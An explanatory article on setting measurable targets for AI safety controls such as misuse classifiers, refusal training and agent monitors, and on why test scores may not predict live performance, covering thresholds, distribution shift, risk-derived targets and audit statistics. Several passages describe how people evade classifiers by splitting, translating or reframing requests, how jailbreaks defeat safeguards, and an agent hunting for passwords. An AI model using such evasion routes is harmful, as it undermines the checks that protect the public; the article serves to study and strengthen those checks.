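# Measurable targets for AI safety controls, and why validation scores may not predict live performance

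## Safety controls and the numbers used to judge them

A safety control is a measure meant to reduce harm from an AI system. Before developers release a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write and, increasingly, operate other software), they add controls and test how well these work. The result is usually a number, such as the percentage of dangerous requests in a collection of examples that a filter catches. After release, the filter handles requests from real people. Nobody has labelled these requests, many look unlike anything in the collection, and some come from people who want the filter to fail. Developers increasingly have to commit to such numbers in advance, so it matters how well the numbers predict performance after release.

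Much of the literature calls a safety control a "mitigation". The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members build the most advanced models. Its survey of practice, *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), covers controls ranging from removing dangerous material from training data to checking users' identities. Discussions of measurement most often involve three kinds of control.

One safety control is the misuse classifier, a program that reads each request, and often the reply too, and scores how likely it is to be harmful. If someone asks how to make a pathogen spread more easily, for example, and the score is high enough, the system blocks the reply or sends the exchange to a human reviewer. The classifier may be a second language model told to answer "harmful" or "not harmful", or a model trained for this one job. It may also be a probe, a much simpler classifier that needs much less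 computing power and works on the main model's internal computations instead of its text.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline certain requests, without an outside filter. Developers show it examples of requests it should decline, or reward it for declining them. The model keeps the underlying capability, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, and may refuse a direct request but still comply when the user rephrases it or breaks it into steps.

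Finally, a monitor watches an agent, which is a model that takes actions such as running code, opening files or sending messages. The monitor reads those actions and sometimes the agent's written reasoning. It might raise an alarm if an agent asked to tidy a spreadsheet starts looking for passwords.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

All of these controls come down to a yes-or-no decision, so the same arithmetic serves for all of them. Take an invented test of a misuse classifier on 500 requests. People have read every request and judged 100 of them harmful and 400 harmless. The classifier then makes its own decisions, and the results go into a confusion table, which sets the decisions against the truth:

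| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Let through | 20 | 360 | 380 |
| Total | 100 | 400 | 500 |

Suppose a safety control checks 100 harmful cases and 400 harmless ones, and flags 80 of the harmful cases and 40 of the harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful cases it catches, is 80%. Its miss rate, the share of harmful cases it fails to catch, is 20%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags, is 10% (40 out of 400). Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, is about 67% (80 out of 120).

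Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse. In this table one flag in three is wrong, although a false positive rate of 10% may sound like one in ten. Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated within a single column. Precision is calculated along a row that spans both columns, so it depends on how many harmful requests the testers put into the collection.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 440 out of 500, or 88%. That is only 8 percentage points better than a classifier that flags nothing, which would score 80% on the same collection. In its machine learning course, Google advises against using accuracy when one class greatly outnumbers the other, and in safety screening harmless requests usually greatly outnumber harmful ones.

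For refusal training, a refusal counts as a flag, so a false positive is a refusal of a legitimate question, such as a medical one. Developers call this over-refusal. For monitors, testers must also decide whether to count a single action or a whole task as one case, and a monitor can have quite different recall on each. Classifiers have a similar problem. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people can get past them by splitting a malicious request into innocent-looking pieces, or by spreading the pieces over several accounts. If testers label each piece separately, they may correctly mark every piece harmless, and the table will show no miss.

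### The operating threshold

A classifier usually produces a score, say between 0 and 1, and somebody has to decide how high a score must be before the system acts. That cut-off is the operating threshold. The table above might belong to a threshold of 0.5. The same classifier, with the same 500 requests and the same scores, could give the following results at other settings:

| Threshold | Harmful caught (of 100) | Harmless flagged (of 400) | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
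|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 120 | 95% | 30% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 40 | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 60 | 8 | 60% | 2% | 88% |

This trade-off arises because every request that scores above 0.5 also scores above 0.3, so lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 adds flags and removes none. The new flags usually include both harmful and harmless requests, so recall and the false positive rate tend to rise together, and neither can fall. Precision usually falls as recall rises, though it may not fall at every step. To improve recall without raising the false positive rate, developers need a classifier whose scores separate harmful requests from harmless ones more cleanly.

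It follows that a recall figure on its own is worth very little. Anyone can reach 100% by flagging everything.

Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson on spam filters, warns against using 0.5 by default when one error is worse than the other or when one class is rare. If a single miss could help someone build a weapon, a developer may accept a great many false alarms. Most of the users wrongly flagged will be students, doctors and researchers, and if the control annoys enough of them, the developer will soon loosen it. Refusal training has no such threshold, so developers generally have to retrain the model to change the balance between misses and false alarms.

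Some comparisons don't use a threshold. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that the classifier gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one. Suppose two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The harmful request scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 0.75. The collection of 500 makes 40,000 pairs. If the harmful request scores higher in 36,800 of them, the AUC is 0.92. A classifier that scored at random would get about 0.5.

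AUC is useful for comparing classifiers before anyone has chosen a threshold. But it averages performance over all thresholds, and a live control runs at only one. Two classifiers with the same AUC can have very different recall at a false positive rate of 2%, and a company may only be willing to operate around that rate.

### Where the test examples come from

A classifier tends to do well on the examples it learned from, so developers divide their labelled data. *Train, Test, and Validation Sets*, by Wilber and Werness, describes the standard division into three independent parts. The classifier learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set to compare versions and choose settings such as the threshold. They keep the test set for a final check on examples that played no part in the learning or the choosing. The test set becomes less independent if developers repeatedly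 return to it and keep whichever version scores best.

People discussing safety controls often don't distinguish between validation and test sets, and use "validation set" to mean any fixed collection of labelled examples that developers use to tune or check a control before release.

Splitting the data guards against memorised answers but not against unrepresentative data, because a random split only makes the test set resemble the training set. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a case from its authors' own experience. A startup wanted a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. It had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it took blood from university students instead. A classifier could have distinguished the two groups almost perfectly, on training and test data alike,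 by detecting differences in age, hormone levels or diet, but it would have been of little use on actual patients.

A safety team can run into the same problem if hired writers invent the harmful requests while the harmless ones come from ordinary users. The classifier may then learn to recognise the writers' style.

Anyone who uses a test score assumes that future inputs will resemble the test inputs. More exactly, the live cases should come from the same distribution as the test cases, with each kind of input and each label appearing as often. The textbook treats this as the default assumption for a model that developers train once and then ship. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, observe that real applications often violate it.

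### How live inputs depart from the test

Each input x has a label y, harmful or harmless. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives how often each pairing of input and label occurs. Distribution shift means that P(x, y) differs between live use and the test data. P(x, y) equals both P(x)P(y | x) and P(y)P(x | y), so the difference can come from any of these four factors.

The inputs may change while the meaning of "harmful" stays fixed. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. Suppose that 80 of the 100 harmful test requests were in English and 20 in other languages, and that the classifier caught 72 of the English ones (90%) but only 8 of the others (40%), which gives the 80% recall in the table. If harmful requests in live use are half in English and half in other languages, recall drops to 65%, even with the same classifier and policy. A developer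 who knew the live mix could have calculated this drop beforehand, but couldn't do the same for a kind of input that the test set lacked entirely.

The share of harmful cases, P(y), may change instead, which is called prior probability shift or label shift. The mix of requests within the harmful and harmless classes stays the same. In the invented test, one request in five was harmful. In live traffic the share might be one in many thousands, and it might jump for a week after an attack in the news. Recall and the false positive rate stay the same under such a change, because recall is calculated only from harmful requests and the false positive rate only from harmless ones. Precision depends on the share of harmful requests, so it falls when they become rarer.

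The meaning of "harmful" may also change, which is called concept shift. The same requests arrive in the same proportions, but P(y | x) is different. Suppose a developer learns that a laboratory technique is more dangerous than it had thought, and revises its policy. Of the 400 requests that used to count as harmless, 50 now count as harmful, and the classifier had flagged 5 of those. It now catches 85 of 150 harmful requests, so its recall has fallen from 80% to 57% even though its scores are the same. Because the inputs haven't changed either, the developer needs new labels to detect the drop.

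Which of these descriptions fits a control depends partly on what the label means. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "covariate shift" only for problems in which the input determines the label, and "prior probability shift" only for problems in which the label produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. Safety screening can be the first kind of problem if "harmful" means that a text breaks a written policy, because the text determines the label. It is the second kind if "harmful" means that the sender intends harm, because the intention produces the text. In that case, a classifier that sees only the text cannot correctly label both a nurse and a poisoner who type the same sentence about a toxin.

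In the first three cases, the change has nothing to do with the control. Safety work adds a fourth, in which people change their inputs because the control exists. Someone whose request fails tries again by presenting it as fiction, translating it, or splitting it into small steps, then shares whatever works with others. These people need not be malicious. In the textbook's example, a lender finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans more often than applicants in sneakers, and starts using shoes to decide who gets a loan. Soon every applicant wears Oxfords without having become more creditworthy.

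Moreno-Torres and colleagues (2012) set aside shifts in which the inputs and their relation to the labels change together. They thought such shifts were rarer than the other kinds and considered them impossible to solve. Yet they conclude that adversaries in spam filtering and network intrusion can introduce any kind of shift and tend to produce this one. Misuse classifiers face the same kind of shift in ordinary use. A fixed test set can include only the tricks people knew when it was assembled, not the ones they will invent in response to the finished control.

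The company may also find the damage hard to detect. If a new phrasing gets harmful requests past the classifier, the number of flags falls, much as it would if abuse had dropped, and the false positive rate barely changes because harmless use continues as before. Recall is hard to measure from live records because reviewers mostly read what the control flagged, so the harmful requests it missed remain unlabelled among everything it let through.

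Developers, and anyone who uses their figures, therefore rely heavily on measurements made before release. When do those scores predict how well a control will work afterwards?

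## How a testable target is written

Someone has to decide what score is good enough before anyone can ask whether a score predicts live performance. A target states the value that a measured property of the control must reach and how it will be measured, so a control can fail it. Some writers call it a key performance indicator. "The classifier robustly blocks dangerous biology requests" is not a testable target, because no test result could contradict it. If the classifier misses one dangerous request in ten, its developer can still call it robust.

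In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) set a target's value by starting with the amount of harm that society is willing to accept, rather than with the classifier. Most of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI.

### From tolerable harm to a required score

The developer first sets a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed. Campos and colleagues prefer to express this as a probability and a severity per unit of time, such as less than a given chance per year of a given amount of economic damage. Where severity is hard to quantify, they accept a probability for a described scenario. One of their examples is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set the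 tolerance, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does when it limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. Until regulators do so for AI, Campos and colleagues want developers to write down their own.

Next, the developer models how the harm would come about by breaking the path from the AI system to the damage into steps and estimating a probability for each. Past data are scarce, so many of the estimates come from experts. For instance, experts might judge which hacking tasks a model would have to master to add 10 percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company. Those tasks then form a benchmark whose scores relate to real-world risk.

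The developer derives pairs of thresholds from the risk model. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, usually a capability score. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable proxy for how well the controls work. If a model reaches the KRI threshold, its controls must meet the matching KCI threshold. Any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determine the third.

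For example, suppose experts expect 20 people a year to try to make a biological weapon with a new model's help, and think that the model, with no controls, would raise each person's chance of success by one percentage point. That adds 0.2 expected attacks a year. If the tolerance is 0.01 added attacks a year, or roughly a 1% chance of one, the controls must stop 95% of these people. If a more capable model raises each person's chance by two percentage points, the controls must stop 97.5%. If the best available controls stop only 90%, the developer can keep to the tolerance only with a model that raises each person's chance by no more than half a percentage point. Campos and colleagues think developers are usually in this last position. Few controls exist for the most serious risks, so the main thing developers can adjust is the model's capability.

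In this scheme, a KCI threshold gives a measurable sign of whether the controls work well enough, and it expresses the combined effect of several controls as one number. A developer can therefore decide how much protection it needs before deciding how to provide it. In the invented case, refusal training that stops 80% of the people and a classifier that stops 75% of the rest would together stop 95%, as would one very good classifier on its own.

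For controls on a released model, Campos and colleagues suggest counting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, either as a benchmark score or as the number of jailbroken exchanges per month. For protection against theft of the model, they accept a graded security level where no continuous measure exists. They give one full example of pairing a model's test score with a required control, which they label fictional. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, its developer must maintain security level 3 to keep the yearly risk of about $500 million in economic damage below 1%. But auditors award the security level as a grade, and it cannot be calculated from a confusion table. Protection against theft also does not stop a criminal from misusing the model through an ordinary account. Campos and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that such quantitative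 links remain hard to establish.

### What a missed number means

If the controls can't reach the KCI threshold, Campos and colleagues require the developer to pause development until the controls can. Engineers of self-driving cars handle a missed threshold differently. Their safety standard, UL 4600, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. In an example from slides by Koopman (2021), the main claim is that the car avoids pedestrians. This depends on smaller claims that the car detects pedestrians, steers around them, and stops if it can't. Tests and simulations support each smaller claim.

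A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a metric with a threshold, attached to one claim in the safety case. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, Philip Koopman and Aaron Kane (2021) point out that a 1% miss rate on one camera means little on its own, because other sensors may detect what the camera misses. The miss rate becomes an SPI once engineers have worked out how low it must be for the claim to hold and have made that the threshold. If the measured value later crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the engineers must repair the argument. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) note that a claim can also fail while every SPI attached to it stays within its threshold. They therefore propose further indicators to detect, for example, accidents that occur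 without warning from any lower-level SPI.

Developers keep measuring after release under both schemes. A missed KCI threshold means that the control is too weak and the developer must strengthen it or stop, whereas an SPI violation means that part of the reasoning behind the safety case was wrong. Suppose a classifier passes its test with 95% recall, and users then find a phrasing that gets past it nearly every time. A developer with only a KCI could add the phrasing to the training data, measure 95% again and carry on. With an SPI, the developer would also have to withdraw the claim that its test requests resembled real ones, and check what else depended on that claim.

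An SPI violation doesn't by itself stop anything, and Koopman and Kane distinguish SPIs from monitors that shut a vehicle down. If the safety case allows one incident of a given type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may be the one it allows or the start of a trend, and only the whole fleet's records can show which. Ratiu and colleagues list responses ranging from revising the safety case or lowering the cars' speed to grounding the fleet, with the choice depending on an analysis of how much the risk has risen. For a model that might help someone make a weapon, that leaves a lot to decide under pressure, so its target needs the fixed consequence of a KCI as well as the re-examination that follows an SPI violation.

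A "dynamic" safety case is one that engineers revise as operating data arrive. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) uses safety measurements to revise the risk assessment underlying the safety case for an aircraft that taxis by itself. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical language model developer that keeps attacking its own safeguards after release. The developer pays a red team, a group of people who try to defeat the safeguards, and records how long they take to get answers to a set of harmful requests. It then uses a risk model to estimate expected harm from those times, since the extra effort makes some would-be attackers give up and leaves others with less time for the rest of their project.

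The developer releases the model only if the estimated harm is below a threshold. If later attacks push the forecast harm towards the threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. To check that a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because a novice's project takes a long time. They call the month arbitrary, and say it would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. How often a real developer should revise its safety case is still unsettled, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the questions that need research.

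### A target for a biology classifier

A target can borrow its claim from the SPI, and its threshold and its consequence from the KCI. The remaining parts come from asking how a developer could pass the test with a bad classifier. With invented details, the vague sentence about biology might become this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | The classifier prevents people without specialist training from getting substantial help from the assistant in making a biological weapon. |
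| Metric | Recall and false positive rate. A harmful case is one person's whole effort to get one answer, with up to ten tries, and counts as caught only if every try fails. A harmless case is one conversation. |
| Population of inputs | Harmful: requests that biosecurity experts consider important steps towards a weapon, put by testers who use every attack method known on the test date. Harmless: a random sample of last month's legitimate conversations about biology. |
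| Threshold | Recall of at least 95% and a false positive rate of at most 0.1%, both at the operating threshold planned for live use. |
| Statistical confidence | The lower 95% confidence limit for recall and the upper one for the false positive rate must both meet the threshold. |
| Measuring procedure | The developer deposits the classifier version, operating threshold, test cases and grading rules with an outside body, then runs the test once. |
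| Action on breach | Before release: no biology answers until the classifier passes. After release: a monthly retest with new attacks. If recall fails, the developer restricts biology answers within 24 hours and re-examines the claim. |

Without the claim, the developer could test the classifier on whichever requests it handles best. The classifier might catch 95% of questions about facts found in any textbook, even though answering them would not bring anyone closer to a weapon.

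The metric needs two rates because recall means little on its own. *Statement 12*, the Australian government's guidance on success criteria for AI systems, warns that a single metric can create false confidence and tells agencies to select several complementary ones. The unit of counting is easier to overlook. If a classifier catches 95% of single requests and its misses are independent, somebody who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of getting through at least once. The risk model above required the controls to stop 95% of people, so 95% recall per request would fall far short.

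A false positive rate is hard to interpret unless you know which harmless inputs it covers. Suppose 1% of harmless conversations are about biology, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of those and no others. Its false positive rate over all harmless traffic is 0.05%, well within the limit, yet it blocks one in twenty harmless biology conversations. The target's false positive rate is therefore measured on a sample of only biology conversations.

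In the invented risk model, the 95% recall target followed from the tolerance for harm. The 0.1% limit on false positives depends on how much obstruction users will put up with, and even that rate would block 1,000 out of every million legitimate biology conversations. A classifier has to meet both targets at the same operating threshold. The invented classifier in the previous section reached 95% recall at one setting and a 2% false positive rate at another, so a developer could truthfully advertise both figures even though no setting achieves both.

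Without the confidence requirement, a classifier could pass a small test by luck. A classifier that catches 19 cases out of 20 has a measured recall of 95%, but one with a true recall of 85% would do at least that well nearly 18% of the time. The developer can use statistics to calculate how many cases the test needs.

Freezing the procedure stops the team from relabeling cases after seeing the results, which may not feel like cheating to the people doing it. Suppose the classifier catches 90 of 100 harmful cases. The team reviews the ten misses and decides, perhaps sincerely, that six of them weren't harmful. Recall rises to 90 out of 94, or 95.7%, and the classifier passes, although nobody reviewed the 90 caught cases as closely. Allowing only one run also stops the team from trying many versions and reporting the best.

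If the target doesn't specify what the developer must do after a miss, the developer can record the miss and release the model anyway, or decide at the last minute that 90% is good enough. Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of their risk management before the final training run, partly because commercial pressure to compromise grows as a release date approaches.

### Measuring with and without the control

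The target above still has a gap, because a system can pass even if its classifier stops few of the harmful cases. Suppose testers try 200 harmful cases with the classifier on and get 10 harmful answers. The system has stopped 95%. They repeat the test with the classifier off and get only 40, because the model refuses or can't answer the other 160. The classifier has stopped 30 out of 40, or 75%. If the next model answers all 200 and the classifier still stops 75%, 50 harmful answers will get through. To close the gap, the developer should run every harmful case with and without the classifier, and calculate the classifier's recall only from the cases that produce harmful answers without it.

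In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argue that companies should test both a version of the model that refuses nothing and the version with safeguards. The first test shows what an attacker could obtain if every safeguard failed. If the unprotected model is dangerous and the protected one refuses reliably, the company may be able to offer it as an online service, but must guard it against theft and jailbreaks. If the unprotected model is harmless and the protected one refuses poorly, release may be fine today, but the safeguards aren't ready for a more capable successor. Neither test alone would give the company all of this information.

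Bowen and colleagues' case study used four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated dangerous knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, mild enough that the models almost never refused. To measure compliance, they had a language model rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier judged unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both got 70–75% of the knowledge questions right, so they would have looked equally risky on that test alone, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with 10–15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about the same as o1 on compliance, but it got only 45% of the knowledge questions right and so had less to reveal if somebody broke its safeguards.

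This measurement is weak because 10–15% of 39 requests is only four to six answers. The two tests also used different kinds of questions, so subtracting one result from the other wouldn't measure the effect of the safeguards. In a later summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen and colleagues call their cut-offs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance arbitrary and present the study as a proof of concept.

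Developers have reason to test both what a model can do and how reliably it refuses, even if one good result may seem to be enough. Refusals hardly matter if the model can't help anyone build a weapon, and a model that refuses reliably is unlikely to reveal what it knows. But Bowen and colleagues say companies also need both results to plan for better models and for safeguards that fail. Developers who derive thresholds as Campos and colleagues do have a more basic reason. The calculation that led to 95% began with the harm the model would do with no controls, and without that figure a developer cannot say how much harm the controls have to stop.

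### How much an uncertain risk model can support

That calculation also relied on guesses. It is reasonable to doubt the threshold because changing one guess moves it so far. If 200 people a year tried to make a weapon with the model's help, instead of 20, the controls would have to stop 99.5% of them.

Supporters of numeric targets largely admit the problem. Campos and colleagues say current methods cannot rigorously show that meeting a KCI threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), risk estimates for advanced AI are mostly qualitative, and the numerical ones often come from experts rather than historical data. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, still found a notable lack of stable scientific consensus. One developer, quoted in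 *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), says no fixed set of metrics can yet establish whether a model has crossed its capability thresholds, and relies on expert deliberation to decide.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, SaferAI's follow-up to the framework, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask experts for a range as well as a most likely value at each step. A computer then samples from the ranges many times to produce a spread of possible outcomes, so decision-makers can see how uncertain the estimate is. Murray and colleagues also argue that numbers are easier to correct than words. If a model predicts ten times as much damage from cyberattacks and none of the increase appears, analysts know they must revise it. A prediction of "significantly" more damage is much harder to refute.

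This works better for cybercrime, which happens all the time, than for biological attacks. Suppose the true rate of biological attacks is 0.1 a year, ten times the tolerance in the invented example. The chance of no attack in five years would still be about 61%, compared with 95% if the controls met the tolerance. The developer would therefore learn very little from several years without an attack about whether its threshold was right.

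Clymer and colleagues argue more modestly that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. They suggest making conservative assumptions to allow for the uncertainty, but warn that too much caution causes false alarms and burdens companies needlessly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* likewise recommends that reluctant developers publish the thresholds they currently use, even if these are only cautious placeholders.

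This seems right, because leaving out the number doesn't remove the guesswork. A developer that approves a release after expert deliberation has still judged that its controls stop enough people, and outsiders can't check that judgement. The uncertainty also affects the threshold much more than the measurement. Testers can count how many test cases a classifier catches without knowing how many people will attempt an attack, and can compare the same result with a new threshold when the risk model changes. A recall of 70% would fail whether there were 20 attempts a year or 200.

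## What statistics says about moving from a test score to live use

Suppose a misuse classifier scored 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate in its test, and its developer now uses it to screen 10 million conversations a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. If both rates hold exactly in live use, the classifier catches 95 of the day's 100 harmful conversations. It also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, which is about 10,000 false alarms. So 95 of its 10,095 flags are correct, a precision of about 0.9%.

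In the test, precision was 99.9%. The developer used a balanced test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, and the classifier flagged 950 of the harmful ones and 1 of the harmless ones. It makes errors at the same rates in both places, but live traffic has about 100,000 harmless conversations for every harmful one. If π is the prevalence, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

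precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

With π = 0.5 this gives 99.9%, and with π = 0.00001 it gives 0.9%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is what limits software that detects computer break-ins. The same is true here, where perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000. The balanced test could hardly distinguish a classifier that good from the present one, because the present one has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 harmless requests without a false alarm.

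A developer who compares classifiers by overall accuracy may even choose the worse one. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that letting language models reason before deciding made them more accurate at detecting unsafe text. But at a 1% false positive rate, reasoning lowered one safety classifier's recall from 40.0% to 13.8%. Even that false positive rate would mean 100,000 false alarms a day in the screening example.

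A classifier with 0.9% precision can still be useful. A flag raises the chance that a conversation is harmful from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 106, so the developer can run a slower, more careful check on just the 10,095 flagged conversations when running it on all 10 million would be too expensive. If this check confirms 95% of the true catches and 1% of the false alarms, about 90 harmful conversations and 100 harmless ones remain flagged. This works only if the two checks make mostly different mistakes. The second check also can't catch the 5 harmful conversations that the first one missed, because it runs only on flagged conversations.

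### Looking for the misses

Reviewers can measure live precision from the flagged conversations alone, but to measure recall they must also look for misses. The 5 misses are among 9,989,905 unflagged conversations, so a reviewer reading these at random would have to read about 2 million to expect to find one. At a minute each, auditing a single day's conversations this way would take one person nearly 17 years of full-time work. About a third of such audits would find no misses, because each of the 5 misses has an 80% chance of falling outside the sample.

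Estimating the rate of misses takes far more labels than finding a single miss. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) calculates how many randomly chosen items people must label to estimate a rate to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, they must label 95,941 items. For 1 in 2 million, the same formula gives about 192 million items, or 19 days of the example's entire traffic.

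To reduce the cost, Wei and colleagues recommend stratified sampling. A classifier scores every unflagged conversation, and the auditors sort the conversations into bands by score. They then read a larger share of the bands where misses are likelier. Because this would exaggerate the total, they reweight what they find. If they read half of a band, each miss they find there counts as two. With 100,000 labels and two bands, an audit might look like this:

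| Band | Conversations | Misses | Conversations read | Weight of each miss found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores just below the threshold | 100,000 | 4 | 50,000 | 2 |
| All lower scores | 9,889,905 | 1 | 50,000 | 198 |

The auditors should find about two of the four misses in the upper band, which gives the right number after weighting. They have only a 0.5% chance of finding the single miss in the lower band. Usually they find nothing there and estimate recall at 95 out of 99, or 96%. If they do find it, they count it as 198 misses and estimate recall at about 32%. The estimated number of misses is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many audits, but this gives a developer little assurance about the result of a single audit.

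Stratified sampling works well when errors are less rare. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested it on a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages in a central bank's notes from talks with firms. Over 1,000 repeated samples, random and stratified sampling both put the classifier's recall at about 95% on average, but the stratified estimates varied much less. When Wei and colleagues estimated how many personal attacks remained visible in six Reddit communities, stratified sampling needed 15–42% fewer labels than random sampling. It needed fewer labels even though their scoring model was trained on a different community, so the model didn't have to match the audited traffic closely.

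Auditors can also sample likely errors more often within each band. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) tested this on six datasets in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. With 100 labels on a set of handwritten digits, it reduced the estimate's mean squared error to about a ninth of that from random sampling. The gains depend on how useful the scores are. On breast cancer data, sampling by an unhelpful score without bands did slightly worse than random sampling. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also warn that very misleading scores can cancel the gains from combining bands with score-based sampling.

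None of these trials involved misses anywhere near as rare as 1 in 2 million. At least 1.5% of the comments in the Reddit study were personal attacks, and the lowest error rate in the six datasets was 0.44%.

This kind of audit is also bad at finding harmful conversations that a misuse classifier scores very low. Suppose users discover a phrasing that the classifier scores near zero, and 100 more harmful conversations a day get through in the lower band. Recall falls to 95 out of 200, or 47.5%. Auditors who read 50,000 lower-band conversations still have about a 60% chance of finding none of these 100, and would then keep reporting recall of about 96%. If they skip the lower band, they can't find any of them, and reweighting can't correct the estimate. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021), on measuring classifiers for rare categories, therefore uses a method that gives every item some chance of selection.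 Forming the bands with a different model from the one under audit may also help, because the classifier's own score puts its most confident mistakes in the band that auditors sample least.

### How many test cases a claim needs

Since live audits cost so much, most claims about recall rest on test cases with known labels. To claim with 95% confidence that recall is above 95%, a developer needs to test 59 harmful cases and miss none. If recall were exactly 95%, the chance of catching 59 in a row would be 0.95^59, or 4.8%. For 58 in a row it would be 5.1%, just above the 5% limit. A developer needs 93 cases to allow one miss and 124 to allow two.

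The 59-case test is small but hard to pass. A classifier with a true recall of 98% passes it only about 30% of the time. If the developer decides beforehand to use 311 cases and allow nine misses, the test supports an equally strong claim, and the same classifier passes about 90% of the time. A classifier whose true recall is exactly 95% will fail either test at least 95% of the time, so a developer needs a classifier with a higher true recall to demonstrate 95%. The 950 catches out of 1,000 in the screening example support a claim of only about 93.7%, so they would fail a 95% target that applies to the lower confidence limit.

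When no failures occur in n independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The limit is the rate p at which seeing no failures would have a probability of 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, this gives np ≈ ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged doctors and surgeons to remember this "rule of three" when they read about a complication rate of zero.

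Even if reviewers read 10,000 unflagged conversations from the screening example and find none harmful, up to 3 in 10,000 could still be harmful by the rule of three. That would be almost 3,000 misses a day. With 95 harmful conversations caught a day, recall could be as low as 3%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same reasoning to eight public test suites. A model that gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of one popular suite, could still have a harm rate of 0.57% on prompts of that kind. Showing that the rate is at most 1% takes 299 prompts with no harmful answers, and showing that it is at most 0.1% takes 2,995, more than the 2,100 in the largest suite. The number of trials needed keeps growing in proportion as the limit gets smaller. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate of at most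 one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure. A single failure also raises the number needed. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) gives 299 trials without a failure as enough to claim 99% reliability, but 473 if one of them fails.

False positive rates need large samples for the same reason. One false alarm in 1,000 harmless test requests is a measured rate of 0.1%, but the true rate could be nearly 0.5%. At that rate, the classifier would raise 47,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000.

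These calculations assume independent test cases, but safety test sets often contain many rewordings of the same request. A classifier that catches one rewording will probably catch the others, so each adds less information than a new request would. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of cases in a group of rewordings and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 59 catches count as about 31 independent ones and support a claim of roughly 90% recall instead of 95%. Kaur calls this an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the groups for the final figure.

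Correlations in real test sets can be much stronger. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) analysed results from Anthropic's models on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When he allowed for questions that shared a passage, the standard error tripled, so the test was about as informative as one with 1,000 independent questions.

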